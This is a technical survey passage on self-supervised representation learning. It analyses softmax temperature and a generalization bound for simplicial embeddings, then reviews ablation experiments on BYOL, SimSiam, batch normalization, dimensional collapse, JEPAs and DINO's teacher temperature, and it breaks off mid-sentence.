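Take a group of 13 scores, SEM's default size, in which twelve are equal and one is 0.1 higher. The softmax gives the leader $e^{0.1/\tau}$ times the weight of any other score, so the leader's probability is

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + 12\,e^{-0.1/\tau}}.$$

| Temperature τ | Leader's probability | Each other probability | Derivative of the leader's probability with respect to its own score |
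|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| 0.1 | 0.18 | 0.07 | 1.5 |
| 0.03 | 0.70 | 0.02 | 7.0 |
| 0.01 | 0.9995 | 0.00005 | 0.05 |
| 0.005 | 0.99999998 | 0.000000002 | 0.000005 |

At τ = 1, the lead of 0.1 hardly matters, and the output stays close to the uniform value of 0.077 on every coordinate. At τ = 0.01, the same lead gives a nearly one-hot output, because the effect depends on the size of the lead relative to the temperature. *On the Edge of Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2025) includes a lemma showing that if the largest score leads the runner-up by γ, every other output is at most $e^{-\gamma/\tau}$. Many small probabilities can still add up to a large one, so the temperature needed for a nearly one-hot output also depends on the number of scores. In the worst case, τ has to fall in proportion to γ divided by the logarithm of that number.

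If two scores tie for the highest, softmax gives them equal probabilities at any temperature τ. *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023) shows that with two scores, the output tends to a one-hot vector as τ falls to 0 if one score is larger, but stays at (½, ½) if they are equal.

### The derivative of the softmax

The last column of the table comes from the matrix of derivatives of the outputs $p$ with respect to the scores $s$:

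$$\frac{\partial p}{\partial s} = \frac{1}{\tau}\left(\mathrm{diag}(p) - pp^{\top}\right).$$

The derivative of output $p_i$ with respect to its own score is $p_i(1-p_i)/\tau$, and with respect to the score of another output $p_j$ it is $-p_ip_j/\tau$. Lowering τ raises the factor $1/\tau$ but pushes $p_i$ towards 0 or 1, which makes $p_i(1-p_i)$ shrink exponentially. In the example, the derivative peaks at about 7 near τ = 0.03, where the largest output is roughly two thirds, and falls below $10^{-39}$ at τ = 0.001.

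The derivative does not vanish everywhere. *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz* (Nair, 2025) proves that a softmax can stretch a small change in the scores by a factor of at most $1/(2\tau)$, and that no smaller bound holds for all scores. The stretch approaches this bound when two outputs share nearly all the probability equally. At τ = 0.01 the bound is 50, but in the example with a lead of 0.1, no small change in the scores is stretched by a factor of more than 0.06.

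An example with two scores per image shows both effects. Suppose the dog photograph has scores (0.05, 0), the bus (0, 0.05) and the rose (0.15, 0). At τ = 1, the dog's output is about 0.035 from both the bus's and the rose's. At τ = 0.01, the distance to the bus's output grows to 1.40 because their largest scores are in different coordinates, while the distance to the rose's output falls to 0.009 because their largest scores are in the same coordinate.

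The vanishing derivative can also stall training. Lavoie and colleagues warn that too low a temperature during pre-training makes the gradients vanish. Whether this happens depends on the loss applied to the softmax outputs. *K-Means as the Zero-Temperature Limit of Normalized RBF Assignments* (2026) studies softmax outputs that assign points to clusters. At a very low temperature, the derivative of the assignments fell to $10^{-28}$, yet the gradients of the clustering objectives approached the ordinary K-means gradient instead of vanishing. Gradients do vanish for a loss whose derivative stays bounded, such as the squared error on the assignments, because the gradient is the product of that derivative and the vanishing one.

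When cross-entropy is applied directly to the softmax output, its derivative contains $1/p_i$, which cancels the small factor. For a target distribution $q$, the gradient with respect to the scores is $(p-q)/\tau$, which is large whenever a sharp output disagrees with the target. DINO trains its student this way. SEM has a projector between the softmax and the loss, so the loss does not cancel the small factor, and groups with one dominant entry receive almost no gradient.

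### Cells of inputs with the same leaders

Lavoie and colleagues used the shrinking distances to prove a theorem comparing a classifier trained on the softmax outputs with one trained on the raw scores. Both are trained after pre-training, with the encoder frozen, and the softmax temperature can differ from the one used to train the encoder.

The proof follows the method of Xu and Mannor's *Robustness and Generalization* (2010), which divides the space of possible examples into cells. If a classifier's loss varies little within each cell, its loss on a new example should be close to its loss on training examples from the same cell. In the SEM proof, two examples share a cell if they have the same label and their largest coordinate is in the same position in each of the $L$ groups. For example, two dog photographs share a cell if coordinate 4 is the largest in the first group for both, coordinate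 9 is the largest in the second group for both, and the remaining groups match in the same way.

Let $n$ be the number of training examples, $n_k$ the number in cell $C_k$, and $B$ the largest possible loss. The gap between the expected loss on new examples and the average training loss is at most

$$B\sum_{k}\left|\Pr(C_k)-\frac{n_k}{n}\right| \;+\; \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\left|\,\mathbb{E}[\text{loss}\mid C_k]-\text{average training loss in } C_k\right|.$$

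The sum on the left is a counting error, which measures how far each cell's share of training examples differs from its true share. The temperature affects only the sum on the right, which is a within-cell error.

To bound the within-cell error, Lavoie and colleagues assume that the loss changes by at most $R$ times the distance between two classifier inputs. Within a cell, the loss then varies by at most $R$ times the largest distance in that cell. For a single group, the largest squared distance is

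$$\varphi(\tau) = \sup_{q,\,q'}\,\|\sigma_\tau(q)-\sigma_\tau(q')\|^2,$$

where $\sigma_\tau$ is the softmax and $q$ and $q'$ range over all permitted score vectors with the same largest coordinate. The $L$ groups together contribute at most $L\varphi$. Theorem 1 follows. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\text{expected loss} \;\le\; \text{training loss} + R\sqrt{L\,\varphi(\tau)} + c\,\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{n}}.$$

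For the classifier on raw scores, φ is the largest squared distance between the score vectors themselves, and $c$ is the same.

The assumption about $R$ can fail even for the 0–1 loss, which Lavoie and colleagues give as an example of a loss with $B = 1$. This loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, so it jumps wherever the classifier switches between the two, and no finite $R$ exists unless all the switches fall between cells.

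### How φ falls to zero

The proof requires that all scores lie between −1 and 1 and that the largest score in each group exceed every other score by at least some margin Δ > 0. The gap between the largest score and any other score in its group is therefore between Δ and 2.

If the leads are $\delta_2,\dots,\delta_V$, the leader's output is $1/(1+\sum_j e^{-\delta_j/\tau})$. It is smallest when every lead is Δ and largest when every lead is 2. Any other coordinate has its largest output when its own score trails by only Δ and the remaining ones trail by 2, and its smallest output in the opposite case. Let $u = e^{-\Delta/\tau}$ and $w = e^{-2/\tau}$, the weights of a score that trails the leader by Δ and by 2. Lemma 4 squares the differences between the extremes and adds them up, which in this notation gives

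$$\varphi(\tau) \le \left[\frac{1}{1+(V-1)w} - \frac{1}{1+(V-1)u}\right]^2 + (V-1)\left[\frac{u}{1+u+(V-2)w} - \frac{w}{1+w+(V-2)u}\right]^2.$$

As τ falls to 0, both fractions approach 1 for the leader and 0 for the other coordinates, so the differences disappear and φ goes to 0. The table gives the bound for $V = 13$ and $\Delta = 0.1$, and the resulting factor $\sqrt{L\varphi}$ for $L = 5{,}000$ groups.

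| Temperature τ | Lemma 4 bound on φ | $\sqrt{L\varphi}$ at that bound |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.008 | 6.4 |
| 1 | 0.86 | 66 |
| 0.1 | 1.53 | 88 |
| 0.05 | 0.55 | 53 |
| 0.02 | 0.006 | 5.5 |
| 0.01 | 3 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.04 |

As τ decreases, the bound first rises and then falls toward zero. It is small at τ = 10 because every output is nearly uniform, so the outputs are close together even for inputs in different cells. It reaches about 2.9 near τ = 0.35, then falls steeply once τ is well below the margin Δ. For small τ it is approximately $V(V-1)e^{-2\Delta/\tau}$, so with V = 13 scores it drops below 0.01 only when τ is less than about a fifth of Δ.

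Part of the hump is slack, because Lemma 4 lets every coordinate reach its extreme at once even though each output's coordinates must add up to 1. A simpler argument caps φ at every temperature. Let $a$ and $b$ be the largest probabilities of two outputs that peak at the same coordinate. Each output's sum of squares is at most its largest probability, and the dot product of the two outputs is at least $ab$, so their squared distance is at most $a + b - 2ab$. This is never more than $1 - 1/V$, which is about 0.92 for 13 scores.

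But φ rises as τ falls from 1 to 0.1. At τ = 1 the largest probability cannot exceed 0.38, and the same inequality limits φ to 0.47. At τ = 0.1 the squared distance is 0.72 between the sharpest permitted output and the flattest one whose largest probability is in the same coordinate. A moderate reduction in temperature can therefore increase the spread within a cell.

### The margin assumption

Lavoie and colleagues argue that the margin assumption usually holds in practice because Δ can be as small as a computer's rounding error. The assumption is harmless with a margin that small, but the limit has no practical use because τ would have to be even smaller than Δ. If Δ is almost 0 and τ = 0.01, Lemma 4 gives a bound of 3.85, which is looser than the cap of 0.92 that needs no margin. With no margin, φ does not vanish as the temperature falls. A group whose scores are almost tied keeps a flat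 output, a group with a clear leader becomes one-hot, and the squared distance between the two approaches $1-1/V$.

Near-ties are common in trained networks. Lavoie and colleagues trained BYOL with SEM on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, and measured the entropy of every group for every training image. At temperatures of 0.01 and 0.1, the histogram of entropies had a peak at $\ln 2$, the entropy of an even split between two coordinates, which they attribute to many groups having two elements close to 0.5. In a group split 0.55 to 0.45, the margin between the top two scores is only 0.2τ. This is smaller than the temperature, so Lemma 4 does not force the outputs of such groups together. Someone training a classifier could apply a much lower temperature to the same scores, but it would have to be far below the smallest margin in the data.

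### Comparison with raw scores

By Theorem 1, the softmax also reduces φ by at least $\tfrac34(V-1)$ at every temperature. Without the softmax, φ is $(2-\Delta)^2V$, which is 46.9 for $V = 13$ scores and a margin of $\Delta = 0.1$. Lavoie and colleagues conclude that the advantage of SEM should grow with $V$ and with $L$, which multiplies φ.

Much of this advantage comes from the change of scale. Raw scores can differ by almost 2 in every coordinate, whereas softmax outputs lie between 0 and 1 and sum to 1. Dividing the raw scores by 100 would cut their φ by a factor of 10,000 without changing what a linear classifier can learn from them, since the classifier could multiply its weights by 100. Its $R$ would then be 100 times larger, and $R\sqrt{L\varphi}$ would not change. The theorem does not account for this because it uses the same $R$ for both classifiers. The same objection applies to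 the small φ at τ = 10, where the outputs for all inputs are close together and a classifier needs large weights to separate them.

The result at very low temperatures does not depend on scale in this way. With a margin of 0.1 and τ = 0.01, two outputs in the same cell lie at most 0.0006 apart in any group, while outputs with different leaders lie about 1.4 apart, and rescaling the outputs does not change the ratio of these distances.

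### Different cells stay apart

The spread between cells can be as wide as possible even as φ vanishes. Two different one-hot vectors are $\sqrt2$ apart, so if two inputs have different leaders in all 5,000 groups, their representations are $\sqrt{2 \times 5{,}000} = 100$ apart. Total variance over the whole dataset can still reach its maximum, about 4,615 for the default SEM. Lowering the temperature can also increase variety by another measure, the rank of the matrix of softmax outputs. *Unpacking Softmax* (Masarczyk, Ostaszewski and colleagues, 2025) bounds the singular values of such a matrix and finds that scaling up the scores raises its rank.

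A low temperature makes distinct inputs within the same cell indistinguishable. *When Graph-JEPA Learns the Wrong Thing* reports a similar loss within hidden categories of input. The two cases differ in scale, since SEM can have an enormous number of cells. A low temperature completes the collapse if all inputs fall into a single cell, but if each input falls into its own cell, the loss of spread within cells affects no pair of inputs in the dataset.

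A softmax does not always prevent collapse either. Obando-Ceron, Mayor and colleagues (2025), in *Simplicial Embeddings Improve Sample Efficiency in Actor-Critic Agents*, added SEM to networks that learn to control simulated robots. They argue that because the outputs in each group add up to 1, the representations cannot vanish and their total variance stays away from zero. The representations indeed cannot vanish, because the squares of a group's outputs always add up to at least $1/V$. But the variance can be exactly 0 in one-hot collapse, where the outputs also add up to 1. Obando-Ceron and colleagues did measure a higher effective rank with SEM, which is evidence that their networks kept more variety.

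### The hidden number of cells

The constant $c$ in Theorem 1 comes from the counting error. Lavoie and colleagues bound that error with a standard inequality for the frequencies of $K$ outcomes, which gives

$$c = B\sqrt{2K},\qquad K = (\text{number of classes}) \times V^L.$$

The constant depends on $L$ and $V$ but not on the temperature or on whether the classifier uses a softmax, so it cancels when we compare the two bounds. For CIFAR-100, with 50,000 training images, a largest loss of 1 and $\delta = 0.05$, the counting term is 0.44 with one group of 13 scores. With two groups it is 1.58, which exceeds the largest possible loss. With 5,000 groups, $K$ is about $10^{5572}$ and the counting term is about $10^{2784}$. The bound then places no limit on the error rate, with or without SEM.

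Bounds of this kind are weak when the number of cells is large, and *Supervised Metric Learning with Generalization Guarantees* (2013) describes them as generally not tight for this reason. *Robustness Implies Generalization via Data-Dependent Generalization Bounds* (Kawaguchi, Deng and colleagues, 2022) partly fixes this by replacing $K$ with the number of cells the training data occupy, multiplied by a logarithm of $K$. (Kawaguchi is also a co-author of the SEM paper.) This helps a great deal when the data fill few cells, but not enough at SEM's default size. There the logarithm is about 12,800, and because cells are split by label, the CIFAR-100 training images must occupy at least 100 of them. Even if they occupy only 100, the counting term exceeds 60.

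The theorem only compares upper limits on the gap between test and training loss. Suppose the true gap is 0.03 with raw scores and 0.04 with a softmax. Upper limits of 500 and 50, respectively, would both be correct but would rank the classifiers in the wrong order. Good performance also does not require a small φ. *Gentle Local Robustness implies Generalization* (2024) points out that a model that generalizes well may come from an algorithm that is not robust in this sense. SEM raised accuracy in experiments, but the theorem does not establish that smaller distances within cells were the reason.

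### The cost in expressivity

Lavoie and colleagues argue that a low φ helps generalization. But as the temperature falls, the classifier has less information with which to fit the training labels, and the training loss can rise. They therefore recommend choosing τ to balance generalization against training loss.

Lowering the softmax temperature τ gradually removes all information about a group except which coordinate is largest. For example, one photograph of a dog might have scores (0.5, 0.4, −1) in some group and another (0.5, −1, 0.4). The largest coordinate is the same in both, but the second-largest differs, which might separate two breeds. The Euclidean distance between their softmax outputs is 0.45 at τ = 1, 0.38 at τ = 0.1 and 0.00006 at τ = 0.01. In exact arithmetic, a classifier with very large weights could still tell the outputs apart at τ = 0.01, but they become identical in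 the limit τ → 0.

At that limit each group can take only $V$ values, so the whole representation can take $V^L$ values, and the entropy of the representation, and with it the information that it can carry about the input, is at most

$$L \log V.$$

With base-2 logarithms, 5,000 groups of 13 give an upper bound of about 18,500 bits, while 16 bits are enough to distinguish all 50,000 CIFAR-100 training images.

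The ceiling depends far more on the number of groups than on their size. In *Compositional Discrete Latent Code for High Fidelity, Productive Diffusion Models*, Lavoie, Noukhovitch and Courville (2025) kept only the index of the largest coordinate in each SEM group and used the resulting list to guide an image generator. They compared three ways of dividing 131,072 outputs. The ceiling is 384 bits with 32 groups of 4,096, 1,280 bits with 128 groups of 1,024, and 4,096 bits with 512 groups of 256. The codes with more groups gave better images.

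An encoder reaches the ceiling only if each of the $V$ coordinates is the largest equally often in every group and the groups vary independently. If the same coordinate is the largest in a group for every input, that group carries no information. If this happens in all groups, the representation carries 0 bits at any $L$ and $V$. The ceiling does not apply strictly at positive temperatures, because the outputs vary continuously and can also carry information about the smaller coordinates.

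## Experiments that remove parts of BYOL and SimSiam

The linear models predict that BYOL needs its predictor and its stop-gradient, and that a slow teacher helps. Researchers have tested these predictions on full-size networks by removing or changing one part, retraining, and comparing linear-probe accuracy. Only the few variants that add a softmax have a temperature.

### BYOL's teacher and predictor

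Grill and colleagues trained each variant of BYOL on ImageNet for 300 epochs with a ResNet-50 and averaged the accuracy of three runs. They first varied the starting value of the teacher's averaging rate $m$. Accuracy was 72.5% with a starting value of 0.99, 69.8% with 0.999 and 68.4% with 0.9, so the exact rate matters little within this range. Training failed when the teacher copied the student at every step, and the paper's accuracy figures for this variant range from 0.3% to 5.5%.

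They then removed the predictor and the teacher in turn, with and without the negatives of a contrastive loss.

| Predictor | Moving-average teacher | Accuracy without negatives | Accuracy with negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 72.5% (BYOL) | 70.9% |
| yes | no | 0.3% | 69.1% |
| no | yes | 0.2% | 70.7% |
| no | no | 0.1% | 69.4% (SimCLR) |

The rows without a teacher also have no stop-gradient, because gradients flow through both branches. Without negatives, only the complete BYOL learns anything. Adding negatives makes every variant work, and the predictor and teacher then make little difference.

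In the table, adding negatives also lowered BYOL's accuracy from 72.5% to 70.9% when the softmax over samples had a temperature of 0.1, the best value for SimCLR. At 0.3, BYOL with negatives reached 72.7%.

Raising the predictor's learning rate can largely replace the slow teacher. Grill and colleagues made the teacher a copy of the student and found that doubling the predictor's learning rate raised accuracy from 5.5% to 62.8%, while a tenfold increase raised it to 66.6%. Accuracy fell to 8.3% when they also raised the projector's rate tenfold, so the predictor has to learn faster than the network that feeds it. This agrees with the linear theory, in which a higher predictor rate lets more directions escape collapse. Grill and colleagues suggest that the slow teacher keeps the predictor close to the best possible one. To test this, they computed the best linear predictor for each batch and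 used it without a slow teacher. This avoided collapse, but its 52.5% accuracy was well below BYOL's 72.5%.

*Run Away From your Teacher* (2020) also removed the predictor and measured how evenly the outputs covered the sphere. Without the predictor, the two views of each image matched too closely and the outputs of different images became less evenly spread.

### SimSiam's stop-gradient and predictor

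Chen and He trained SimSiam on ImageNet for 100 epochs, also with a ResNet-50, and it reached 67.7% accuracy. Removing only the stop-gradient reduced accuracy to 0.1%, which is chance. The loss immediately fell to its minimum and the standard deviation of the scaled outputs went to 0, which confirms that the projections collapsed completely.

Removing the predictor also caused collapse, with 0.1% accuracy. Freezing the predictor at its random starting weights gave 1.5%, but the loss stayed high, so the network had failed to converge rather than collapsed. Keeping the predictor's learning rate constant while the encoder's rate decayed gave 68.1%, slightly better than the standard recipe.

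Simple algebra explains why SimSiam collapses without a predictor. With $\mathcal{D}$ for the negative cosine similarity and $z_1$, $z_2$ for the projections of the two views, the loss becomes

$$\tfrac12\,\mathcal{D}(z_1,\mathrm{sg}(z_2)) + \tfrac12\,\mathcal{D}(z_2,\mathrm{sg}(z_1)).$$

Without the predictor, each half of SimSiam's symmetrized loss sends a gradient into one branch. Together the halves give exactly half the gradient of $\mathcal{D}(z_1,z_2)$, so the stop-gradient only halves the step. This argument does not apply to a loss that uses only one half, but Chen and He found that this version also fails without a predictor.

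Other design choices mattered less. SimSiam's accuracy stayed between 66.1% and 68.1% for batches of 64 to 2,048 images. Chen and He also replaced the cosine similarity with a cross-entropy between softmax outputs, and training still did not collapse. They took the softmax over the output coordinates, as in DINO.

SimSiam works without a moving average, whereas BYOL without one scored at most 5.5%. The two methods also differ in their optimizers, learning rates and projectors, and BYOL can work without the average under other settings, as the runs with a faster predictor show. The average is therefore necessary in BYOL's original recipe but not for avoiding collapse in general.

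Chen and He proposed that SimSiam alternates between two problems, much as k-means clustering does. It updates the network while holding each image's target vector fixed, then recomputes the targets from the network. The best target for an image would be its average output over all possible views. SimSiam uses a single random view instead, and the predictor may compensate by learning to output the average. To test this, they removed the predictor and used a running average of each image's past outputs as its target, which reached 55.0% accuracy. They also tried recomputing the targets only once every 10 or 100 training steps, which worked slightly better than standard SimSiam. Chen and He acknowledge that their hypothesis does not explain why training avoids collapse.

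### A predictor on both branches

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *How Does SimSiam Avoid Collapse Without Negative Samples?*, disputed the idea that the predictor stands in for an average over views. If it did, an explicit average should work at least as well. They used the average of 10 or 25 views of each image within the same batch as the target, and both runs collapsed. A running average over past training steps avoided collapse and reached 46.57%, possibly because, unlike the average within a batch, it includes outputs from earlier versions of the network.

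They then rearranged SimSiam's parts in four ways.

| Arrangement | Output through which the encoder learns | Target | Collapse | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimSiam | predictor's | projector's | no | 66.62% |
| No predictor | projector's | projector's | yes | 1% |
| Symmetric predictor | predictor's | predictor's | yes | 1% |
| Mirror SimSiam | projector's | predictor's | yes | 1% |

The symmetric version collapses because a predictor on both branches acts as the last part of a larger encoder, leaving the method without a predictor. The mirror version also collapses, even though it is asymmetric. To avoid collapse, the gradient has to pass through the predictor and the target must not pass through it.

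To explain this, Zhang and colleagues scale each output $Z$ to length 1 and split it into the batch average, $o$, and a remainder, $r$, specific to the image. In a complete collapse, $r = 0$ for every image. Matching two views pulls one output towards the other. Because every output contains $o$, this pulls every image's output partly towards the same vector.

One experiment used a simple loss that attracts the other view of an image and repels one randomly chosen image, which reached 36.21% accuracy. Repelling only the average component of the random image raised accuracy to 47.41%, while repelling only the remainder caused training to collapse. The useful part of a random negative was therefore the batch average it shares with the other negatives, and its individual features acted as noise.

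One analysis of SimSiam splits the target into $Z_b = P_b + (Z_b - P_b)$, where $P_b$ is the predictor's output for the same view. Using only $P_b$ as the target would give the symmetric loss, which collapses, so the difference $Z_b - P_b$ must prevent collapse. According to this analysis, the average component of the difference pushes outputs away from their shared centre, and the remainder reduces the correlation between coordinates. In support of this, a predictor consisting only of a single bias layer was enough to prevent collapse. This account of SimSiam is less direct than the evidence on negatives, because it follows gradients at the output, while training changes weights that all images share. DINO relies on a related operation, centering, which subtracts an average from the teacher's output.

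### The dispute over batch normalization

A batch normalization layer shifts and rescales each activation using its mean and standard deviation over the current batch, so the output for one image depends on the others in the batch. In a 2020 Imbue blog post, *Understanding self-supervised and contrastive learning with "Bootstrap Your Own Latent" (BYOL)*, Abe Fetterman and Josh Albrecht argued that BYOL relies on this dependence. They had accidentally left batch normalization out of the projector and predictor, and their network learned nothing.

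A ResNet-18 trained with BYOL on STL-10 for ten epochs reached 57.7% accuracy with batch normalization in the projector and predictor, and 28.3% without it. An untrained network scored 28.8%. Layer normalization, which rescales each image's activations using that image alone, gave 29.4%. One batch normalization layer was enough for learning, giving 55.3% in the projector or 48% in the predictor. Without batch normalization, the average cosine similarity between projections of different images was 0.9999, a nearly complete collapse. With it, the average was 0.27, compared with 0.88 for two views of the same image.

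Fetterman and Albrecht concluded that batch normalization acts as an implicit contrastive loss. It subtracts what the images in a batch have in common, so BYOL learns how each image differs from the average. Zhang and colleagues later found that negative examples are useful because they also subtract this common part.

Longer runs in Imbue's appendix to the post complicated this conclusion. The collapsed network eventually recovered, and with LARS, BYOL's optimizer, it did not collapse at all. Both networks still had batch normalization in the encoder. When Fetterman and Albrecht replaced it with group normalization, which also treats each image separately, the network trained with ordinary gradient descent collapsed almost immediately and never recovered. LARS fixed this at a learning rate of 0.2 but not at 0.1. LARS sets a separate rate for each layer and raises it where gradients are small,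 as they are in the early layers of a collapsed network.

A suitable weight decay also let a network escape collapse after about 100 epochs, and its final accuracy was 56%. In the linear models, by contrast, weight decay pushes the weights towards collapse. Those models can collapse only to zero, whereas Fetterman and Albrecht think a real network reaches a constant output through a few large weights, which weight decay shrinks.

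Richemond, Grill and colleagues, a group that included many of BYOL's authors, replied in *BYOL works even without batch statistics* (2020). They confirmed the observation on ImageNet with a ResNet-50 but rejected the explanation.

| Normalization in BYOL | Images in a batch affect one another | Accuracy after 1,000 epochs |
|---|---|---|
| Batch normalization | yes | 74.3% |
| None | no | 0.1% |
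| None, with adjusted starting weights | no | 65.7% |
| Group normalization and weight standardization | no | 73.9% |

For the adjusted start, they passed one batch through a network with batch normalization, recorded each layer's means and standard deviations, and built them into the network's initial scales and offsets. They then trained without the normalization. Weight standardization, used in the last row, rescales the weights instead of the activations. For that run they also retuned the learning rate, the weight decay and the teacher's averaging rate.

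Richemond and colleagues concluded that batch normalization mainly compensates for badly scaled initial weights. Bad scaling hurts BYOL twice, because the same network also produces the targets. Their results rule out the claim that BYOL needs to compare images implicitly. Batch normalization alone does not prevent collapse, since SimSiam has it and still collapses without the stop-gradient. When Chen and He removed batch normalization from SimSiam's projector and predictor, accuracy fell to 34.6%, but the outputs did not collapse.

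### What removing a part can and cannot show

Researchers call these experiments ablations. If training fails without one part, the rest of that setup needs the part, but the result does not show why. BYOL without normalization fails completely, which is equally consistent with a hidden contrastive loss and with bad initial scaling. Only the later experiments, which corrected the scaling without letting images interact, could distinguish these explanations.

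Removing one part often changes the effect of another. For example, SimSiam's stop-gradient has almost no effect without the predictor. Researchers have also usually tuned the remaining settings for the complete method, so a run may fail because of its settings, as happened when negatives were added to BYOL at SimCLR's temperature. Successful runs are more informative about whether a part is necessary, because a single success without it shows that it isn't always needed.

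BYOL can avoid collapse without its slow-moving teacher if the predictor learns faster or the loss includes negatives. This suggests that the teacher, the faster predictor and the negatives have some effect in common, but ablations cannot identify it. Most of these experiments used only one encoder size and one dataset.

### Partial collapse when the encoder is small for its data

*Understanding Collapse in Non-Contrastive Siamese Representation Learning*, by Alexander Li, Alexei Efros and Deepak Pathak, tested SimSiam with networks of different sizes. On ImageNet, SimSiam scored 68.1% with a ResNet-50 but only 30.0% with the smaller ResNet-18. With the ResNet-18, BYOL scored 47.6% and the contrastive method MoCo-v3 scored 53.8%.

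They trained SimSiam on between 1% and 100% of ImageNet, always for 500,000 steps, and tested the encoders with a classifier that labels each image by its nearest neighbours. Accuracy peaked at 5% of the images for ResNet-18 and 10% for ResNet-34, and training on more data made the representations worse. This decline could not be detected from the loss on held-out images, which kept falling as the training set grew. It was not ordinary overfitting, because with 10% of the data or more, the losses on training and held-out images were almost identical.

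Making the network deeper did not help. A ResNet-34 has nearly twice as many weights as a ResNet-18 but scored only 16.8%, and a 50-layer network of the same width scored 17.5%. A 26-layer network with wider representations (2,048 numbers instead of 512) reached 61.7% with fewer weights than the ResNet-34. Li and colleagues suspect that each extra narrow layer can lose more information.

The small encoders suffered from dimensional collapse. Chen and He's check, the standard deviation of each coordinate, can miss this, because two coordinates may both vary widely while one merely repeats the other. Li and colleagues therefore used the singular values $\sigma_1 \ge \dots \ge \sigma_d$ of the encoder's representations. They computed the share of the total in the first $j$ values, which they call the cumulative explained variance, and averaged it over all $j$:

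$$\text{AUC} = \frac1d\sum_{j=1}^{d}\frac{\sigma_1+\dots+\sigma_j}{\sigma_1+\dots+\sigma_d}.$$

With four singular values of 6, 3, 1 and 0, the cumulative shares are 0.6, 0.9, 1 and 1, and the AUC is 0.875. If only one value is nonzero, the AUC is 1. If all are equal, it is $(d+1)/(2d)$, which is 0.625 for four directions and about 0.5 for the 512 directions of a ResNet-18 representation. A higher AUC means more collapse. The measure ignores overall scale, so it does not detect a uniform shrinking of all representations, and it is undefined when they are all identical.

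Less collapse does not always mean better representations. The ResNet-18 trained on 1% of ImageNet did not collapse, but it was less accurate than the one trained on 5%, which collapsed slightly and had a much lower loss. Across 22 small SimSiam models, a linear fit explained 21% of the variation in linear-probe accuracy using the AUC alone, 6% using the loss alone, and 95% using both. At the same loss, a 0.1 higher AUC was associated with about 8 points lower accuracy. The fit covers only ResNet-18 and ResNet-34 encoders trained with SimSiam, so its coefficients may not apply to other methods.

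Since small datasets caused no collapse, Li and colleagues split ImageNet into 100 chunks and trained the network on each in turn, keeping the total number of steps the same. The single-pass version discarded each chunk after use, while the cumulative version kept all earlier chunks. A hybrid version switched to ordinary training on the whole dataset after 40 chunks.

| Order of the data | ResNet-18 | ResNet-34 | ResNet-50 |
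|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary repeated passes | 30.0% | 16.8% | 68.1% |
| Cumulative | 33.0% | 22.2% | 67.7% |
| Single pass | 44.5% | 45.0% | 55.9% |
| Hybrid | 48.3% | 50.3% | 67.6% |

The single pass prevented collapse in both small networks. It harmed the ResNet-50, which had not collapsed before and now forgot earlier chunks. The hybrid model began to collapse right after the switch but recovered, and it ended slightly above BYOL for ResNet-18. Li and colleagues do not know why training in chunks helps.

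A ResNet-18 can learn much better representations than it does when trained with SimSiam directly. Li and colleagues trained one to copy the outputs of a SimSiam ResNet-50, and it reached 58.9%. The way SimSiam trains the small network was therefore what limited it, although copying requires training a large network first.

BYOL did not collapse with the same ResNet-18, which Li and colleagues attribute to its moving average. Among other differences from SimSiam, BYOL also raises its learning rate gradually over the first ten epochs. Adding this warm-up to SimSiam lowered ResNet-18's accuracy to 28.4% but raised ResNet-34's from 16.8% to 35.8%, so the lack of warm-up explains part of SimSiam's failure with ResNet-34 and none of it with ResNet-18.

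### Transformers and joint-embedding predictive architectures

SimSiam's training recipe has not transferred directly to vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches. Li and colleagues reached only 6–10% accuracy on ImageNet with small vision transformers, and they could not tell whether the cause was poor settings, the short representations of 384 numbers or the architecture itself.

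Joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPAs) train transformers successfully. Most keep BYOL's main parts, but the predictor fills in the representations of hidden regions of the input instead of matching a second crop. I-JEPA, the image version, uses a stop-gradient and a moving-average teacher. Giakoumoglou, Giakoumoglou and Stathaki (2026), in *A Stochastic Latent Variable Generalization of Joint-Embedding Predictive Architectures*, added a random variable to the predictor to represent the different ways a hidden region could be filled in. The loss term for this variable limits how much information the variable can carry about the target but does not constrain the encoder's outputs, so they kept the moving-average teacher and its stop-gradient.

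*Drive vs. Decay* gives the moving average a limited role. In its linear model, each direction near the collapsed state grows or shrinks at a rate $\lambda$ that satisfies

$$\lambda^2 + (\beta+\sigma)\lambda + \beta\sigma(1-\mu) = 0,$$

where $\beta$ is the speed at which the teacher follows the student, $\sigma$ the decay force and $\mu$ the ratio of drive to decay. A positive solution, which means growth, exists only when $\mu > 1$, whatever the value of $\beta$. The teacher's speed therefore affects how quickly the encoder leaves the collapsed state but not whether it does. Multiplying the predictor's initial weights by a factor multiplies the drive by that factor and the decay by its square, so a smaller predictor makes escape easier.

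More than 800 runs on tabular data with linear encoders were consistent with the theory. The predictor's initial scale and the amount of masking determined whether training collapsed, while the moving average controlled its speed. The theory covers only the escape from complete collapse early in training, so the moving average could play a larger role later.

Results on other kinds of data differ on how well a slow teacher prevents collapse. *What masking geometry works best for EEG foundation models?* (2026) trained JEPAs on brain recordings with a moving-average teacher and no extra loss against collapse, and no run triggered any of its three alarms. Two of the alarms trigger when the loss exceeds 10,000 or drops below 0.001 within 500 steps, so they would catch divergence or complete collapse but could miss a collapse of only some directions. The paper also cites Mo and Tong (2024), who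 found that I-JEPA's moving average does not reliably prevent complete collapse. In *Clin-JEPA* (2026), which trains on health records, the encoder and predictor could learn together only after a warm-up phase. Both versions that collapsed did so within 800 steps.

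## Experiments on teacher temperature in DINO

DINO's student and teacher share one architecture, with no predictor. DINO avoids collapse by changing the teacher's output in two ways, one of which is a low softmax temperature. The softmax is computed over the output coordinates of a single view. A low teacher temperature prevents uniform collapse, but on its own it causes one-hot collapse.

### From prototype scores to the loss

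Caron and colleagues ran most of their experiments on ViT-S/16, a small vision transformer that splits an image into patches of 16 by 16 pixels. DINO makes two large views and several small ones from each image. The student processes all of them and the teacher only the large ones, so the student often has to predict the teacher's output for most of an image from a small part of it.

In each branch, a projector reduces the encoder's representation to 256 numbers and scales them to length 1. The dot products of this vector with $K = 65{,}536$ prototypes are the scores, written $s_k$ for the student and $t_k$ for the teacher. The outputs are

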